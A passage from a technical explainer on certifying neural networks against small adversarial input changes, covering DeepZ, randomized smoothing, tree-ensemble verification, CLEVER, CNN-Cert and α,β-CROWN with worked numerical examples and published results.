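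Singh and colleagues also derived rules for sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped functions that some networks use instead of ReLU. Their program handles fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (which add a layer's input back to its output). They tested it on the first 100 test images of each dataset. These are the results for their large networks:

| Network | Hidden units | ε (ℓ∞) | Properties proven | Average time |
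|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| The same | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| The same | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

Time grows with ε because more ReLUs can then be either active or inactive, and each of those adds an error term. The results look far better than the interval notebook's, but most of the difference may come from the networks. Singh and colleagues trained all of theirs with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to certify, while the notebook used a network with ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 radius is also only a fifth of the one RobustBench uses.

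On a smaller network, DeepZ proved as much as Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier, and was up to 2.5 times faster. Unlike Fast-Lin, it is also sound under floating-point arithmetic, because it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. That guarantee comes from the C code that Singh and colleagues wrote, so a PyTorch version of DeepZ does not automatically have it.

### Randomized smoothing

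ART's smoothing module adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the class that the model predicts most often. Because it only runs the model, it needs no rules for particular layers. ART's *art.estimators.certification.randomized_smoothing* page documents a function that returns the chosen class and a certified radius. The default failure probability is 0.001, and the smoothed classifier can abstain when the votes are too close. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, so a user who deploys the original model instead has no guarantee.

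### Certificates for tree ensembles

Banks and insurers often use tables of customer data rather than images, and tree ensembles are popular for such data. IBM Research extended ART to tree ensembles in version 1.0 with business users in mind. The verifier for these models uses a method from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), developed for decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees.

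A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income is below 30,000, and ends at a leaf, which holds a value. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. An ensemble adds up the values from all its trees, so the attacker wants the combination of leaves with the most harmful total. Some combinations are impossible because no single input reaches all of their leaves.

Suppose an ensemble of two trees approves a loan if their total is positive, and the applicant's only input is x = 0.5, which an attacker can change by up to 0.2. The first tree gives −1 if x is below 0.4 and +2 otherwise. The second gives +2 if x is below 0.6 and −1.5 otherwise. Adding each tree's worst value gives −2.5, which wrongly suggests that an attack could succeed, because x can't be both below 0.4 and at least 0.6. The possible totals are 1, 4 and 0.5, all positive, so the decision is robust.

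To find the possible combinations of leaves, Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every leaf the attacker can reach. They connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a common point. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) states that every possible combination corresponds to a clique, a set of leaves all connected to each other, with one leaf from each tree.

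Checking every clique gives an exact answer, but is practical only when there are few trees or few input features. For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues merge small groups of trees, treat each clique in a group as a leaf of a bigger tree, and repeat this for a limited number of levels. Then they add up the worst value from each remaining group, whether or not those values can occur together. The total is at least as pessimistic as the exact answer, so the certificate is sound.

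The *art.metrics* page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lists default limits of two leaves per clique and two levels, so ART considers at most four trees jointly. Raising these limits makes the bounds tighter but verification slower. The verifier accepts only models wrapped as decision-tree classifiers, and returns the average certified radius over a dataset and the verification error at a given ε. The average can hide inputs that have no certified protection. If half the inputs have a radius of 0 and half have a radius of 0.2, the average is 0.1.

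Some later work changes the trees instead of the verifier. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues study "large-spread" ensembles, whose thresholds are so far apart that one small change to a feature can't affect two trees. Verification takes polynomial time for these ensembles.

### CLEVER, an estimate that resembles a certificate

CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, starts from a sound argument. Let g be the margin between the predicted class and a rival. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance anywhere in the ball, then no change smaller than g(x₀)/L can bring the margin to zero. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights, and this is the exact formula given earlier. For a deep network L is hard to compute, so CLEVER estimates it:

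1. Pick random points in a ball of radius R around the input, in batches.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point and take its dual norm, which measures how steep g is there.
3. Keep the largest value from each batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper limit, which serves as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

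If the margin is 10 and the estimate of L is 4, the score is 2.5. But if g has a slope of 8 in some small region that the random points missed, the guaranteed distance is only 1.25, and an adversarial example may exist at distance 2.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He showed that gradient masking misleads CLEVER as well as attacks. For instance, the earlier model that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth gets the highest possible score, R, because its gradient is almost always zero.

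CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They use the raw class scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and sample many random points, so some are likely to fall outside a masked region. For layers such as rounding, they compute the gradient with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues do in their attacks. Goodfellow had also argued that every function on a digital computer is a step function, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The developers reject this argument on CLEVER's GitHub page because standard software computes the gradients of the intended function without trouble.

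They seem right about ordinary networks, where the steps caused by limited precision are tiny. But when a model deliberately rounds its input, using a stand-in gradient doesn't make the guarantee hold. Suppose a model takes one pixel, x = 0.349, rounds it to one decimal place, and has a margin of 3.8 minus ten times the rounded value. The pixel rounds to 0.3, so the margin is 0.8. If CLEVER computes the gradient as though rounding left the pixel unchanged, it gets a slope of 10 and a score of 0.08. Yet raising the pixel by 0.002, a fortieth of the score, makes it round to 0.4, which lowers the margin to −0.2 and fools the model.

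The reply makes CLEVER a better estimate, which can be useful for comparing similar models. The score is still not a certified radius, even for a network without rounding, because the slope could be steeper between the sampled points.

ART's "empirical robustness" score can also overstate robustness. It comes from a single attack, so for each input on which the attack succeeds, it gives only an upper bound on the minimum distortion. The documentation nevertheless describes it as equivalent to the minimal change an attacker must make.

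### Far more models to attack than to certify

ART can attack almost any model it can wrap. Release 1.20.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet but added recent versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page. None of the four certification tools described here covers object detectors or speech recognisers. For classifiers, the interval and zonotope methods need a rule for every operation in the model, and the clique method works only on tree-based models. Only smoothing accepts any classifier architecture, if the model is in PyTorch or TensorFlow 2 and the user is willing to deploy the smoothed version.

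Some of these gaps are just missing code. ART can attack a scikit-learn logistic regression model, but none of the four tools accepts one in that form. With two classes, this is a linear classifier, so the exact formula given earlier would apply. Attention is harder because it involves products. Multiplying two zonotopes gives terms such as e₁e₂, which no zonotope can represent exactly, so someone has to derive a new approximation before writing any code.

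## CNN-Cert: certificates computed through convolutional layers

CNN-Cert certifies convolutional networks by bounding every nonlinear operation above and below with two linear functions. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, until a single linear function of the pixels bounds the margin from below. The formula for linear classifiers then applies to this function.

CNN-Cert builds directly on two methods from 2018. Fast-Lin computes such bounds for ReLU networks, and CROWN extends them to other activation functions (the nonlinear functions that follow each weighted sum). Both handle only fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. A convolutional layer can be rewritten as a fully connected one, but the result is large and nearly all its weights are zero. Boopathy and colleagues kept the convolutions as they are and added rules for other layers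 common in image networks.

### Two lines around each activation

Suppose the input y of a ReLU lies between l and u. As in DeepZ, the ReLU needs an approximation only if l is negative and u is positive. CNN-Cert then encloses it between two lines:

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

Here σ is the activation function, the αs are slopes and the βs are shifts. The upper line for a ReLU joins the two ends of its graph, so its slope is u/(u − l) and β_U is −l. If y lies between −1 and 3, for example, the upper line is 0.75(y + 1), which equals 0 at y = −1 and 3 at y = 3.

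The lower line can vary more than the upper one, because any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 stays under the ReLU. Fast-Lin always reuses the upper line's slope, while CROWN and CNN-Cert can choose a different one. In the example, the area between the ReLU and the lower line is 4.5 with slope 0, 1.5 with Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75, and 0.5 with slope 1. The CNN-Cert-Ada version adapts the slope to each ReLU's range, while the CNN-Cert-Relu version uses Fast-Lin's lines.

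The same form covers sigmoid, tanh and arctan. Between 0 and 2, for instance, tanh bends downwards, so the line joining the curve's endpoints on that range lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. A range that straddles zero takes more care because the curve bends upwards below zero and downwards above it.

### Working back to the input

The next layer computes weighted sums of these activations, and the sign of each weight determines which line to use. To bound 2h₁ − 3h₂ from above, CNN-Cert needs the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. It therefore splits each filter W into its positive weights W⁺ and its negative weights W⁻. The upper bound has

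coefficients A_U = W⁺α_U + W⁻α_L,

constant B_U = W⁺α_Uβ_U + W⁻α_Lβ_L + b,

where b is the layer's own constant. Swapping U and L gives the lower bound.

These bounds are linear in the values that enter the activations. Those values are themselves weighted sums of activations one layer further back, so CNN-Cert substitutes and repeats. When it reaches the pixels, it has

A_L·x + B_L ≤ f(x) ≤ A_U·x + B_U

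for every x in the ball. The lowest value the left side can take within distance ε of the original image x₀ is

−ε‖A_L‖q + A_L·x₀ + B_L, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This calculation uses the dual norm again and works for any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. The result was exact for a linear classifier, but here it is a lower bound whose tightness depends on how closely the lines fit.

### An example with two pixels

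Consider an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both 0 to begin with. One filter adds them and the other subtracts the second from the first, so that

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let the margin be 3.5 − h₁ − h₂, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to ε.

Both filter outputs range from −2ε to 2ε. Under interval propagation, h₁ and h₂ can each reach 2ε, so the margin could fall to 3.5 − 4ε.

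CNN-Cert draws the upper lines, which have slope 0.5 on this range:

h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + 2ε) and h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 2ε).

The margin subtracts both activations, so its lower bound uses both upper lines. Substituting them gives

3.5 − h₁ − h₂ ≥ 3.5 − x₁ − 2ε.

The second pixel has cancelled out. Since x₁ is at most ε, the margin is at least 3.5 − 3ε.

The true minimum is higher still. When both ReLUs are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. The sum is also at most 2ε when only one is active.

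| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.5 − 4ε | 0.875 |
| Linear bounds | 3.5 − 3ε | 1.167 |
| Exact calculation | 3.5 − 2ε | 1.75 |

The remaining gap comes from the upper lines. If the attacker raises x₁ by ε and leaves x₂ unchanged, each ReLU outputs ε, but each upper line has the value 1.5ε.

The gain over intervals depends on bounding the margin as a single output. Boopathy and colleagues give a test that subtracts the highest possible score of the rival class from the lowest possible score of the predicted class. If the predicted class scored 3.5 − h₁ and the rival h₂, the bounds would be 3.5 − 2ε and 2ε, and the radius would drop to 0.875, no better than with intervals. Building the subtraction into the last layer's weights avoids this loss.

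The choice of lower slope can matter just as much. If the margin is 3.5 − h₁ + h₂ instead, its lower bound needs the lower line for h₂. Slopes 0 and 1 leave the same area on this symmetric range, but slope 0 certifies every ε below 1.75, which is the exact limit, while slope 1 certifies only those below 1.167. Choosing the slope with the smallest area is therefore a rule of thumb, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network.

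### From bounds to a radius

CNN-Cert needs the range of every activation's input to draw its lines. It finds these ranges by treating each layer in turn as the network's output and running the whole backward calculation from that layer. The ranges widen as ε grows, so in general the bound on the margin isn't linear in ε and no simple formula gives the radius.

CNN-Cert therefore searches by bisection. It tries a value of ε, raises it if the bound on the margin is positive and lowers it otherwise. In the two-pixel example, ε = 1 gives a bound of 0.5 and passes, while 1.5 gives −1 and fails. Then 1.25 fails, 1.125 passes, and the search converges to 1.167. Boopathy and colleagues' program takes 15 steps. Stopping early makes the radius a little smaller, but it is still valid because each ε that passes has its own proof.

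### Residual, normalization and pooling layers

A residual block passes its input y through two convolutions with an activation between them, and then adds y to the result. CNN-Cert bounds the inner path as usual and then adds 1 to the coefficient of y, which does not loosen the bound. For example, if the inner path's output is at most −0.4y + 0.3, the block's output is at most 0.6y + 0.3.

Batch normalization rescales values using their mean and variance. During training these come from the current batch of images, but the finished network uses stored averages. The finished layer therefore only multiplies by one constant and adds another, so CNN-Cert's rule for it is exact.

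Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, so its bounds are planes in several variables. If input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and each input could be the largest, the upper bound is

γ + Σ (uᵢ − γ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ).

CNN-Cert keeps γ between the highest lᵢ and the lowest uᵢ and, if possible, chooses it so that the slopes add up to 1. The upper plane equals the true maximum whenever one input is at the top of its range and the others are at the bottom, but it can be far too high elsewhere. For four inputs between 0 and 1, γ is 0.75, the lower bound is the average of the inputs, and the upper bound is the average plus 0.75. If all four inputs are 0, the upper bound is 0.75, although the true maximum is 0.

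CNN-Cert's rule for max pooling is sound, but the paper on Ti-Lin, a later tool, reports that its own linear bounds for max pooling give tighter certificates with almost the same amount of computation.

### How much work the convolutional form saves

Five 3 × 3 filters turn a 28 × 28 image into 26 × 26 × 5 = 3,380 values. A fully connected layer that computes the same values has a matrix of about 2.65 million weights. Each output depends on only nine pixels, so only 30,420 of these weights, about 1.1 per cent, can be nonzero. CNN-Cert saves space by storing coefficients only for the patch that each output depends on. The repeated weights of a convolutional layer don't add to this saving, because the ReLUs at different positions have different ranges and the coefficients therefore vary with position.

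The patches grow as the calculation moves back through the layers. With 3 by 3 filters, they are 5 pixels wide after two layers and 17 after eight, more than half the width of an MNIST digit. The running times that Boopathy and colleagues derive reflect this. For images r pixels wide and m layers of n filters, each k pixels wide, the time grows as

r²m⁶k⁴n³ for CNN-Cert and r⁶m²n³ for the fully connected version.

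Dividing the second expression by the first gives (r/mk)⁴. With r = 28 and k = 3, this ratio is about 470 for two layers and about 1.9 for eight. The formulas omit constant factors, so the ratios indicate a trend and don't predict actual speed-ups.

Boopathy and colleagues say CNN-Cert takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction. That seems too generous, because by their formula doubling the number of layers multiplies CNN-Cert's running time by 64, while an ordinary prediction would take only about twice as long. Their comparison with Reluplex is fairer, because CNN-Cert's running time is polynomial in the size of the network.

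CNN-Cert includes Fast-Lin and CROWN as special cases. When it bounds the activations with the same lines as CROWN, it gives the same certificates, and it ran 2.5 to 11.4 times faster in the paper's tests. Its lines for S-shaped activations fit better than CROWN's and improved the certificates by up to 260 per cent.

### How large the certificates are

Boopathy and colleagues tested CNN-Cert mostly on ten random test images per network so that slower methods could finish. Using 100 images changed the averages little. On a four-layer MNIST network, for instance, the average ℓ∞ bound was 0.0492 with ten images and 0.0500 with 100.

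For each image, CNN-Cert picked one rival class at random and certified only that this class could not overtake the predicted one. The full certified radius is the smallest bound over all nine rival classes, so the published averages probably overstate it.

These are some of the ℓ∞ results from Boopathy and colleagues for networks made only of convolutions and ReLUs. The attack column gives the average size of the changes that two minimum-norm attacks found.

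| Network | CNN-Cert-Ada | Fast-Lin | Attack | CNN-Cert's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 0.0416 | 0.0363 | 0.1145 | 0.06 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0491 | 0.0406 | 0.1488 | 2.33 s |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 0.0237 | 0.0203 | 0.1641 | 13.67 s |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.0147 | 0.0112 | 0.1706 | 422 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 20 filters | 0.0024 | 0.0020 | 0.0200 | 432 s |

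CNN-Cert certifies larger changes than Fast-Lin in every row, by 15 to 31 per cent on the four MNIST networks and 20 per cent on CIFAR-10. The gap between certificate and attack is much larger. The attack found changes 2.8 times the certified size on the smallest MNIST network and nearly 12 times on the largest.

Converting these radii to grey levels depends on how the program scales its images. Carlini's *setup_cifar.py* (2016), which loads CIFAR-10 for a related attack program, divides each stored value, from 0 to 255, by 255 and subtracts 0.5. Carlini's *setup_mnist.py* (2016) does the same for MNIST, and CNN-Cert's training instructions import a module of that name. If CNN-Cert uses this scaling, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.0024 is 0.6 of a grey level. Stored images can change only in whole grey levels, so for an image with this average radius,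 the certificate would not cover even a one-level change to a single pixel. The attack needed a change of about five levels. On the smallest MNIST network, CNN-Cert certified about 11 levels and the attack needed 29.

The gap could mean that the certificates are loose or that the attacks are weak. Boopathy and colleagues could check which on one tiny fully connected network, with two layers and 20 hidden units, because Reluplex could compute its exact minimum distortion, which averaged 0.0830 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attack's average was 0.0871, within 5 per cent of the exact value, but CNN-Cert certified only 0.0371, less than half of it. The loose certificate therefore accounted for nearly all of the gap. Bounds loosen with every layer they pass through, so loose certificates probably explain much of the gap on deeper networks too, although nobody has exact values for those.

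For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the two bounds are so far apart that they give almost no information. CNN-Cert took about an hour and a half per image and certified a lower bound of 0.0003, while the attack's changes averaged 0.4773. The attack was probably weak too, because a change of that size could turn most photographs almost uniformly grey.

### Comparing networks by their certificates

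LeNet is an early convolutional network with pooling layers. Boopathy and colleagues found that a version without pooling had an average ℓ∞ certificate of 0.0273, compared with 0.0120 for the version with pooling. They suggest that CNN-Cert could help find more robust architectures.

In the attacks, the network with pooling was instead harder to fool, requiring changes of 0.1705 compared with 0.1240 without pooling. The order was the same in ℓ2, but in ℓ1 the network without pooling was slightly harder to fool. A certificate's size depends both on how robust the network is and on how well the lines and planes fit its layers, and the planes for max pooling fit badly. Choosing architectures by certificate size might therefore favor those that CNN-Cert handles well over more robust ones.

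On separately trained eight-layer MNIST networks, CNN-Cert's average ℓ∞ certificate was 0.0841 with sigmoid, 0.0237 with ReLU and 0.0124 with tanh. Because the trained weights and the relaxation also differ between these networks, the effect of the activation can't be isolated. CNN-Cert took between 18 and 21 seconds per image on each network, so handling S-shaped functions added little computing time.

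Boopathy and colleagues note that they did not particularly optimise the supplied models for test accuracy. They report average radii rather than certified accuracy.

### A simpler bound that sometimes wins

The cheapest certificate in the comparison uses a global Lipschitz constant. It multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and divides the margin by the product, which takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. Boopathy and colleagues call it very loose, and in ℓ∞ it is. But on the two-layer MNIST network it beat CNN-Cert in the other two norms, as the appendix of Boopathy and colleagues records:

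| Norm | CNN-Cert-Ada | Global Lipschitz bound | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0416 | 0.0071 | 0.1145 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1572 | 0.2574 | 2.6119 |
| ℓ1 | 0.3266 | 0.9868 | 15.3137 |

In the two-pixel example, the Lipschitz bound certifies a larger ℓ2 radius than CNN-Cert does. The filters stretch a change by at most √2, the ReLUs don't stretch it, and the final sum stretches it by at most √2 again. The product is 2, so the Lipschitz bound certifies 3.5/2 = 1.75, which is the exact radius. CNN-Cert certifies only 1.45 because its lines still allow each ReLU's output to rise above its true value.

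The Lipschitz bound gets worse quickly with depth because it multiplies the layers' worst cases, even if no single change to the input can trigger all of them. On the eight-layer MNIST network with five filters, it certified an ℓ2 radius of 0.0017, while CNN-Cert certified 0.0877. If both calculations are correct, a user can run both and keep the larger radius for each image.

The experiments also show that CLEVER, the estimate that resembles a certificate, overestimated the minimum distortion for at least one image. On a residual network with three blocks, CLEVER's average ℓ2 score was 1.07, but the attacks fooled the network with changes that averaged 0.39. CNN-Cert's bound was 0.08, which is small but consistent with the attacks.

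### Where the speed advantage ends

CNN-Cert's advertised speed-up of up to 17 times is over the original Fast-Lin, which stores all the zeros in the rewritten layers. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version of Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, which store only the nonzero weights. That version is the better baseline for judging how much of the speed-up comes from the convolutional form.

On the smallest MNIST network, CNN-Cert was 25 times faster than sparse Fast-Lin in ℓ∞. The speedup fell to 1.9 times with four layers and 1.2 times with eight. CNN-Cert was slower than sparse Fast-Lin on the network with eight layers and 20 filters, where it ran at 0.6 times the speed, and on the largest CIFAR-10 network, where it ran at 0.7 times. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that the speedup shrinks as networks grow, but their main tables don't include the networks on which it disappears.

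On large networks, CNN-Cert improves on Fast-Lin by giving tighter certificates, not by running faster. The certificates are tighter because CNN-Cert uses adaptive lower slopes, which don't require a convolutional implementation. CROWN already allows them for fully connected layers.

Where a comparison was possible, CNN-Cert had a more consistent advantage over methods that solve an optimisation problem. On the four-layer MNIST network with five filters, a method based on linear programming took 853 seconds per image to certify an ℓ∞ bound of 0.0456, while CNN-Cert certified a larger bound of 0.0491 in 2.33 seconds. The linear programming method required too much computation to run on the larger networks. On the tiny fully connected network, however, it gave a better ℓ2 bound than CNN-Cert, 0.9312 compared with 0.7892.

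### Which limits are mathematical

CNN-Cert's derivation requires the input range of each operation and linear functions that bound the operation above and below on that range. Boopathy and colleagues provide these bounds for convolutions, common activations, residual blocks, batch normalization and pooling, but not for attention, softmax, layer normalization or recurrence.

Softmax uses exponentials and a division to turn a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. Attention uses these proportions for mixing. CNN-Cert's formulas don't cover softmax or the products that attention computes with these proportions.

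Layer normalization is similar to batch normalization but computes the mean and variance from the current input. Given two values, 0.51 and 0.49, it turns them into roughly 1 and −1 before any learned scaling. An attacker who swaps the two values by moving each by 0.02 also swaps the outputs. CNN-Cert's rule for batch normalization treats the mean and variance as constants, so applying it to layer normalization could produce false certificates.

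A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its state from each step into the next. For a fixed number of steps, it can be written as a chain of ordinary layers that share weights and receive new input at each step. Extending CNN-Cert to a plain recurrent network with tanh would therefore mostly require keeping track of the shared weights and new inputs. Popular versions with gates would require more, because they also multiply varying quantities together.

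All of these gaps can be closed in principle. A continuous operation on a closed, bounded range has a minimum and a maximum, and constant bounds at those values satisfy the derivation. The difficulty is finding bounds tight enough to stay useful through many layers, as the results for max pooling illustrate.

The derivation also assumes that the network is a chain of blocks, with the residual block as a special case. A different pattern of connections would need its own formula, whereas α,β-CROWN, a later verifier, handles general computation graphs. The formula for the last step assumes that the perturbed input lies in an ℓp ball, so it doesn't directly cover rotating a photograph or replacing a word.

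### Which limits are only in the code

The program covers fewer cases than the derivation. Its documented function for computing certificates takes a single activation function for the whole network and offers only MNIST and CIFAR-10 as datasets. The program accepts models saved with Keras, a library for building networks. One file handles networks with only convolutions and pooling, and another handles more general ones such as residual networks. Boopathy and colleagues tested the program with TensorFlow 1.10 and 1.12, and their setup instructions specify Python 3.6.

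The instructions also give the wrong example command for CNN-Cert-Ada. It is identical to the one for CNN-Cert-Relu, with "relu" where the list of options calls for "ada". Anyone who copies it gets valid certificates, but they are computed with Fast-Lin's looser lines. IBM archived the repository on 22 July 2024, which made it read-only, so nobody can correct the mistake there unless IBM reopens it.

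Porting CNN-Cert to a current framework could fix all of this without changing any of its inequalities, but the ported program would still have no rule for attention.

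## α,β-CROWN: verification beyond one architecture

α,β-CROWN is a verifier for neural networks of almost any design. It computes the same kind of linear bounds as CNN-Cert, but it adjusts them to each problem and, where they are still too loose, splits the problem into cases. It accepts any pattern of connections between layers, provided it has a bounding rule for every operation in the network.

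### One rule per operation

CNN-Cert needs a separate derivation for each pattern of connections. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) removed this step with auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN runs on. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.

auto_LiRPA treats a network as a computation graph, with a node for every operation and an arrow from each result to the operations that use it. Each type of operation has one bounding rule. To bound an output from below, the library works backwards through the graph:

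1. Start at the output with a coefficient of 1.
2. Go through the nodes in reverse order, reaching each node only after all the nodes that use its result.
3. At each node, apply the rule for its operation, which replaces the coefficient on the node's result with coefficients on its inputs and, if necessary, a constant.
4. If several nodes use the same result, add up the coefficients they pass back to it.
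5. At the pixels, use the dual norm to find the lowest value of the linear function, as CNN-Cert does.

A small example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, a ReLU a = ReLU(x), and the output 2 + x − 2a. The backward pass starts with coefficients of 1 on x and −2 on a. Because −2 is negative, the lower bound uses the ReLU's upper line, a ≤ 0.5(x + 1). Substituting this line adds −1 to the coefficient on x and −1 to the constant. The x terms cancel, leaving a lower bound of 1, which is exact because the output equals 2 − |x|. Interval propagation would give −1.

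The ReLU's rule doesn't need any information about the second path from x to the output. Frameworks such as PyTorch compute gradients in the same order, with one derivative rule per operation. Bounding rules are harder to work out than derivative rules, but each has to be worked out only once.

Xu and colleagues used the library to train networks with certificates on three architectures that earlier tools of this kind didn't support: DenseNet, where a layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers; ResNeXt, which runs several convolutional paths side by side; and the transformer. They also reduced the computation needed for such training when there are many classes. With 200 classes, each image has 199 margins to bound, one for each incorrect class. Their technique, loss fusion, makes the training loss the last node of the graph and bounds that single number instead. This allowed them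 to train on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on a reduced-resolution version of the full ImageNet.

The graph represents pixels and weights in the same way, so a user can also let the weights vary and keep the image fixed. Xu and colleagues did this to train a network whose loss provably changes little when its weights do.

### α: slopes chosen by gradient ascent

CNN-Cert picks the lower line for each ReLU with a rule of thumb. α-CROWN treats the slope of that line as a variable, α, and searches for the value that gives the best final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the certificate is sound whenever the search stops.

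The two-pixel network from the previous section shows how this helps. It has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and each pixel can change by up to ε from 0. For the margin 3.5 − h₁ + h₂, the linear bound uses the lower line for h₂ and comes to

3.5 − ε − ε(|α − 0.5| + |α + 0.5|).

With ε = 1.5 and α = 1, the bound is −1, so the verifier can't certify the image. The gradient with respect to α is −3, so lowering α by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.3. Gradient ascent lowers α to 0.5, where the bound is 0.5 and the verifier can certify the image. Lowering α further doesn't change the bound.

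A real network has a slope for every uncertain ReLU, one that can be either active or inactive within the ball. α-CROWN optimises all the slopes together, including those it uses to find the ranges of earlier layers. The calculation uses the same operations as training, so it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). According to MathWorks' guide for MATLAB users, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, computing the tighter bounds takes more memory and time than plain CROWN.

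### Splitting one ReLU into two linear cases

Adjusting the slopes can't tighten the lower bound on the original margin, 3.5 − h₁ − h₂, because that bound uses only the ReLUs' upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. With ε = 1.5, the linear bound is −1, although the true minimum is 0.5.

Branch and bound closes this gap. The verifier picks an uncertain ReLU and solves two smaller problems, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation there. If the bound on a case is positive, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits another ReLU. Starting with h₁, the calculation runs as follows:

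| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −1 | Split h₁ |
| h₁ inactive | 2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | Proven |
| h₁ active | 2 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −1 | Split h₂ |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 3.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | Proven |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | 3.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | Proven |

Three cases cover every input, so the image is certified. The network has four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but the verifier never had to split h₂ when h₁ was inactive.

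Reluplex also splits ReLUs, but α,β-CROWN bounds many cases at once on a GPU. For the collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, the settings that MathWorks copies from α,β-CROWN's developers use batches of 1,000 cases. These networks have only five inputs, so the verifier splits input ranges instead of ReLUs, which narrows the ranges of all later operations. The settings also include PGD with up to 10,000 restarts, because disproving a property requires a counterexample rather than a tighter bound.

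### β: making the bound respect the split

A case such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 covers only part of the ball, but ordinary bound propagation minimises over the whole ball, so its worst point may lie outside that case.

Suppose the pixels range from −1 to 1 and the lower bound for this case, where x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, is 1.5 + x₁ + 2x₂. The minimum of this function over the whole square is −1.5, at (−1, −1), which is outside the case because x₁ + x₂ is −2 there. β-CROWN subtracts β(x₁ + x₂) from the function, with β ≥ 0. This never raises the function within the case, so the result is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1, the function becomes 1.5 + x₂, and its minimum over the square is 0.5. This is also the exact minimum of the original function within the case, at (1, −1).

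In a deep network, the split is usually on a value inside the network rather than on a simple sum of pixels. As the verifier works backward through the network, it subtracts β from that value's coefficient if the split requires the value to be at least 0, or adds β if the split requires it to be at most 0. It then propagates the change to the pixels using the usual rules. The verifier chooses the βs and αs together by gradient ascent.

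If every uncertain ReLU is split, the network is linear within each case, and the best β gives the exact minimum. The method is therefore complete for networks whose only nonlinear operations are piecewise linear, as MathWorks notes.

### Cutting planes and curved functions

Cutting planes, or cuts, are an alternative to splitting. A cut is an inequality that links several neurons and holds for every input in the ball. In the two-pixel network with ε = 1.5, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 3. Separate lines for h₁ and h₂ can't express this, but adding it as a cut gives a margin of at least 0.5 without any splits. Useful cuts are hard to find. α,β-CROWN has two methods for using them, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and BICCOS infers cuts from the results of branch and bound.

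Branch and bound can split a ReLU into two linear pieces. GenBaB extends the method to operations that have no such pieces, including sigmoid, sine and products of two varying quantities. It divides the range of an operation's input into smaller intervals and computes new linear bounds on each. For x² between −1 and 1, the upper bound is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at x = 0. Splitting at 0 reduces the largest error to 1/4, and splitting each half at its midpoint reduces it to 1/16.

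However, the error never reaches 0, so a finite number of splits doesn't give an exact answer as it does with ReLUs. Enough splits should still prove that the margin is positive if its true value is comfortably above 0. GenBaB also has to choose where to split, because a smooth curve has no kink to split at.

### How the 2025 competition worked

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Sixteen benchmarks formed the regular track because at least half the participants voted for them, and the other nine formed the extended track.

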